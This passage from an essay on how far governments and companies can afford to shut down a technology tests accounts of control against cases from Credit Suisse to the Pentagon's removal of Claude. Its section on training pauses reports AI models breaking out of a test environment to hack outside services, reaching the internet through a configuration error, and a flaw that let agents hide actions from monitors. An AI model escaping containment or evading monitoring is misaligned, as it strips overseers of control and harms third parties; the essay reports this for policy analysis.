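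A financial regulator could also list the suppliers that many banks share. The list would show which banks would stop together if one supplier failed, and so where estimating the cost of each bank's stop separately would be misleading. It would not show how much harm the failure would do, because that also depends on whether the affected banks can settle payments by hand. A supplier that serves only three banks may therefore be more dangerous than one that serves every bank.

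Companies' statements to investors may be more reliable than their statements to the public. In another comment on the German study, the economist Tarek Hassan searched transcripts of calls in which executives answer investors' questions. Even at the height of the crisis, gas supply made up only about 2 percent of the risks that German firms mentioned, well below inflation's share. Four weeks after his warning about destroying the economy, the head of BASF told investors how the company was preparing to replace gas. Hassan used software from a company he co-founded, but anyone could run a similar search for AI. It would cover only large listed firms, however, so it would miss public hospitals.

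The most direct method is to find out how much of each essential service's work people could do without AI after an hour, a week and a month. Rehearsals would give better estimates than questionnaires. Somebody would also have to check that the services were not all counting on the same help. If the banks, the grid operator and the hospitals each plan to hire the same 1,000 retired specialists, shutting down AI in any one sector may look manageable, but in a shutdown across all three, only one could hire them all.

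The estimate would probably be a wide range. During the gas debate, a senior adviser to the German chancellor said that nobody could ever know whether a cut-off would cost 2 percent of output or 10, and treated this as a reason to avoid an abrupt stop. But even a wide range can help ministers decide. Suppose they know only that a general stop would certainly work and would cost between 5 and 40 percent of a year's output. They should use it against a fault that will destroy 60 percent, but not against one that will destroy 3 percent. They need a better estimate only if the fault will destroy between 5 and 40 percent.

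## Cases in which a ruinous power was held, used or left unused

Nobody has yet switched off all of a country's AI, but governments and companies have held other powers that would do great damage if used. These cases help test the accounts of control, because the people deciding whether to use such a power rarely knew K and were often unsure that it would work.

### The bank that Switzerland did not wind up

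Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators treat as globally important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the financial system in many countries. According to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, poor strategy, repeated scandals and management errors led clients and investors to lose confidence in the bank. By mid-March 2023, clients were withdrawing so much money that the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency.

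The Swiss authorities had a plan for a bank failure, based on a procedure called resolution that governments agreed on after the 2008 crisis. Officials take charge of the failing bank, make its shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses, and keep its essential services running while they restructure it. Resolution is meant to give governments a less damaging option than an ordinary bankruptcy, which could freeze customers' payments and savings overnight.

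The Swiss authorities did not use their resolution plan for Credit Suisse. Over the weekend ending Sunday 19 March 2023, the government invoked emergency powers and pushed through a takeover by UBS, the other big Swiss bank. Swissinfo reports that the government promised billions in public money to cover UBS's potential losses.

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she had little choice, given the potential economic fallout. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), she was also unwilling to let Switzerland experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank. Her first reason concerns K, and her second at least partly concerns q, the chance that the stop works, because nobody could know how a resolution of this size would go without trying one.

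*2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators and central bankers, calls the bank failures of early 2023 the first real test of the procedure on a larger scale. The review concludes that the Swiss had an "executable alternative to the solution they deemed preferable", though this alternative would still have needed public money (quoted in finews.asia, *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover*).

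The minister and the board could both be right, since a resolution might have worked and still done much more damage than the takeover. In that case, the government was able to wind up the bank but had good reason not to. Neither is impartial, however, because the board wrote the procedure and the minister had to defend her decision. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability credits the takeover with quickly fixing a precarious situation, but says it raised questions about whether the rules for such banks are viable at all.

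Both yes-or-no accounts therefore lack facts they need. On the possibility view, the authorities had the power only if the resolution would have succeeded, which nobody can now find out. The threshold view depends on how much damage the resolution would have done, and we have only the minister's opinion that the damage would have been too great.

The plan probably mattered even though nobody used it. FINMA treated it as a last resort in case the takeover failed, so the authorities could bargain over the weekend without facing an ordinary bankruptcy on Monday. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said the authorities had options that had not existed ten years earlier.

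A graded account also captures a change that the other two miss. The takeover was possible only because Switzerland had a second bank big enough to absorb the first. A parliamentary inquiry found that the merger helped prevent a global financial crisis (Wenger 2025). But no Swiss bank is big enough to absorb UBS, so the government can't use the same option again. If UBS gets into similar trouble, the cheapest response will probably cost more, although the authorities have all the legal powers they had before.

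### Closing the shops to stop a virus

Early in 2020, governments found that they could close much of their own economies, which few people had expected them to do. In guidance on influenza pandemics published months earlier, the World Health Organization described closing workplaces as a last step, for extraordinarily severe pandemics. On 23 March 2020 the British government told almost everybody to stay at home and ordered most shops to close, and many other governments did much the same.

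The Office for National Statistics found that Britain's output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020 and by about 10 percent over the year. The International Monetary Fund put the fall in world output at about 3 percent. A year earlier, most people would probably have called a 10 percent loss prohibitive.

These falls include losses that would have happened anyway, so they are not K. Frightened people stay away from restaurants even when the law lets them go. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records to compare nearby American businesses under different local rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those percentage points. Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, compared bank customers in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, with those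 in Sweden, which left most of it open. Spending fell by 29 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden.

Both studies suggest that the orders caused about an eighth of the fall. If the same were true of Britain's output, K would have been a little over 1 percent of a year's output rather than 10. This is only a rough illustration, because the studies cover the first weeks of the pandemic and an order to stay at home may itself frighten people into staying there. The studies also leave out lost schooling and missed medical appointments, which belong in K.

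The pandemic therefore increased the harm that a closure could prevent and reduced the loss that a closure would add. If a government had closed the shops in 2019, its order would have caused nearly all of the loss. By late March 2020, many shops were already empty because people were afraid. Similarly, if a fault frightened hospitals into abandoning their AI systems, an official order to switch those systems off would add less to the damage.

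Closures also seem to have done less economic damage with practice. When Britain closed its schools and most of its shops again in early 2021, output fell by less than 2 percent from the previous quarter. The fall was small partly because output was already low and most factories and building sites stayed open. But many firms had also learned over the previous year to sell online and let their staff work from home.

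Some democracies closed shops for months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone who had said in 2019 that none could do so would have been wrong about both what governments were able to do and what they were willing to do, and ministers might have made the same mistake about themselves. This is a problem for any account that measures control by the responses a controller would actually use, as Chin and colleagues' effective variety does, because even the controller may not know what those responses are until the danger arrives.

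### Cutting off the internet

During mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian authorities shut down almost all of the country's internet access on the night of 27–28 January 2011. They also cut off mobile phone service for part of the shutdown. Internet access returned on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated soon afterwards that the five-day shutdown had cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. That is about 0.04 percent of Egypt's annual output, so on this estimate the shutdown was far from ruinous.

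But the estimate is a poor guide to K because it covers only the revenue that telephone and internet companies lost. As the OECD acknowledged, it leaves out losses to the call centres, hotels and online shops that could not work without those services. The estimate could also be too high in one respect, because protests and curfews were already closing businesses, and some customers made their calls and purchases a week later.

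Later estimates of what shutdowns cost often multiply a country's daily output, the share that comes from its digital economy, and the number of days offline. This makes it easy to compare countries, but it assumes that the twentieth day does the same damage as the first, and the result is the same whether or not the country has a fallback.

Iran's government has spent years building a domestic network as a fallback, so that banks and official services can keep running while the country is disconnected from the rest of the world. In November 2019 it cut off most outside access for about a week, and some of those services continued. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, it imposed a near-total shutdown that lasted more than two weeks. Such a shutdown still does harm, but a domestic network lowers K for a government that wants to silence its citizens. As K falls, the government takes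 more control of communications away from its citizens.

Mubarak shut down Egypt's internet to end the protests. The network went down, but Hassanpour (2014) argues in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown spread the protests to more parts of Cairo, because people who could not follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The government could stop the internet at a modest cost, but it could not steer the revolt that way, however much it spent. All three accounts give misleading answers here unless we first say what the government is supposed to control.

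### Rockets with no replacement

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, President Donald Trump suggested saving money by ending the government's subsidies to Musk and its contracts with his companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to decommission Dragon, then the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

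The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's government contracts, worth about $22 billion, and concluded that they could not end most of them because the work was too important to the armed forces and NASA. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and gave no estimate of what cancellation would have cost.

American agencies generally have a legal right to end a contract when it suits them, so "could not" must mean that the consequences were unacceptable. Butler takes the same step from "too harmful" to "impossible", and an accountant applying IFRS 10 might too. On the possibility view, the officials were wrong about their own powers, but they were probably right that they could not drop SpaceX and still launch satellites and astronauts, which was what mattered to them.

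Each side depended on the other, as in Emerson's account of power. SpaceX would have lost one of its largest customers, and the government would have lost its main way into orbit. Musk quickly withdrew his threat, which suggests that carrying it out would have been very expensive for him too. Each could have hurt the other badly, but neither could easily use that power to change the other's behaviour.

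### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were the first from a leading AI company on the department's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

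According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that national security urgently required action. The article adds that the department's chief information officer then gave its staff 180 days to remove all Anthropic products. If Claude was as dangerous as Hegseth claimed, six months was a long time to keep using it, so removing it at once must have looked very damaging.

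The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the announcement. A BBC report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes how Claude worked inside Maven, a Palantir platform that the armed forces use to organise intelligence. Maven fed satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The BBC's sources said that staff used Claude throughout the dispute, including in operations against Iran.

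Claude was still in use when the deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. On 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline and more than seven months after the announcement, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

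Sources give conflicting accounts of the delay. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude widely in the week before its statement of 5 October, and described Claude as part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the department, told the BBC that removing such tools can be painful once they are integrated.

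Even less is known about what the department lost. Michael, defending his own department's policy, said that the move had been "great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling in the department's favor. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued their case by pointing to the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, as an example of what the department could lose by excluding the company. Neither side gave a figure for K.

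Still, K for the complete removal of Claude was clearly much lower in October than in February. The power itself had not changed, but the department had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI and moved its work to their models. On a graded account, this was a gain in control. On the possibility view, the department had just as much control on the day of the announcement, when removing Claude could have disrupted intelligence work on the eve of a war.

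This was a supplier stop. Like customers in the invented country, the Pentagon had competitors to switch to, but it needed seven months to do so. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several models in place, the department should be able to drop any one of them more easily, and each company will have less power over it.

The change would help much less if the department had to stop using AI altogether, because it only lets the department replace one company's AI with another's. If all the models shared a dangerous fault, analysts would have to sort the images themselves, and switching models does not keep them in practice. A country can therefore lose control over its AI as a whole even as it gains control over each supplier.

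The dispute was also about who controlled Claude while the department was using it. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't do national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this reasoning, a customer who can switch a system off may still lack control of it, because the supplier decides what it will and won't do. Anthropic would reply that it was enforcing limits it had stated openly.

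The department's authority was less secure than the invented government's. On 27 August, a federal judge in California had set aside a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. A court can undo a stop that has already worked, and an official has to allow for that when deciding whether a stop is worth the harm it would cause.

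### Companies that paused their own training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

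Anthropic took a similar step. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company restarted internal use of these models the day training resumed.

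OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and then resumed. The bacterium steers in much the same way, and OpenAI could pause twice in three months because neither pause ruined the company.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. That isn't part of K, because OpenAI uses that computing power whether or not it stops anything. Monitoring lets OpenAI make much smaller stops. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false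 alarm, staff are expected to pause that one activity and can leave the rest running.

Pausing training is different from withdrawing a service. A pause mainly hurts OpenAI, because its next model will be late. Customers may have to wait for improvements, but the models they already use keep running. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. A hospital that relied on one of OpenAI's models would probably not have noticed the pause, but it would have needed a fallback the same day if OpenAI had withdrawn that model.

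The September pause was slightly more like a withdrawal, because OpenAI's own staff could not use the company's most capable models as usual. But they could fix the problem and decide when to restart, while a hospital whose supplier withdraws a model can do neither.

A model is easiest to stop before anybody depends on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model, as ways for the company to slow down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Nobody had built a hospital or a military platform around that model. Claude was much harder to remove from the Pentagon because people had been building it into their work since 2024.

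The company that holds this switch also bears most of K, so nobody else has to agree to the loss. But the harm also falls on others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that considered only its own losses would leave much of that harm out of H and pause too rarely. It is also hard to know how much a pause achieves. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

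### How the accounts fare

| Case | Possibility view | Threshold view | Graded account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | control, if resolution would have worked | no control through resolution, if the minister was right about the damage | some control, mostly through the takeover |
| Lockdowns | control in 2019 and 2020 | control only in 2020, if the limit rises with the harm | control in both years, at a lower cost in 2020 |
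| Egypt's internet | control over the network | control over the network | cheap control over the network, very little over the protests |
| SpaceX | control over every contract | no control over most contracts | control mainly over contracts that others could take on |
| Claude at the Pentagon | control throughout | perhaps none in February, control by October | control that grew as other models replaced Claude |
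| Training pauses | control over training | control over training | fairly cheap control over training, which says little about services |

The possibility view correctly separates "too costly" from "impossible". Governments closed their economies in 2020, and the Pentagon removed a tool that its staff considered critical, so a high expected cost doesn't prove that something can't be done. But the view also implies that the Pentagon had as much control over SpaceX as over Anthropic. This leaves out what officials most needed to know, which is that they could replace Claude within months but had nothing ready to replace SpaceX's rockets.

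The threshold view matches the way officials talk. Keller-Sutter said she had little choice, and the officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly decided that they could not end most of them. But it is hard to find a limit that explains these decisions. The British government accepted a year in which output fell by 10 percent, while the Swiss government refused a loss that nobody had measured. An important difference was that Switzerland had another bank ready to take over Credit Suisse, while nobody had a vaccine in March 2020. Whether people will accept a given K depends on both the size of the harm and what else they could do about it.

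This also corrects the cost-weighing rule. Even when q × H is greater than K, a sensible holder won't use a stop if something less damaging would prevent the same harm. A holder may therefore leave a power unused because it can't bear the damage, or only because it has a better option, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

A graded account is best for describing changes in control. With it, we can say that the Pentagon gained control as it adopted other models, and that Switzerland may have lost some by merging its two biggest banks. But it requires estimates that hardly anyone had. Most of these decisions rested on rough guesses about K, and even the later figures for Egypt and the lockdowns leave out a good deal. In practice, we can often tell only whether a cost has risen or fallen, not by how much.

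These cases were chosen because they were dramatic, left public records and illustrate different parts of the problem, so they are not a random sample. A government that quietly puts up with a fault for 20 years because stopping it would be too disruptive rarely makes the news, so tolerated harm is probably much more common than the cases suggest.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because people are more likely to use a power when they expect to survive the consequences, so the stops that have been tried tend to be the less ruinous ones. Germany's experience without Russian gas may look reassuring partly for this reason, though Russia finally cut off the supply. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so nobody has measured how much damage a nuclear war would do today. We shouldn't conclude from lockdowns and training pauses that a general stop on AI would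 be less harmful than people fear, because none of these stops removed a technology from banks, power grids and hospitals on the same day.
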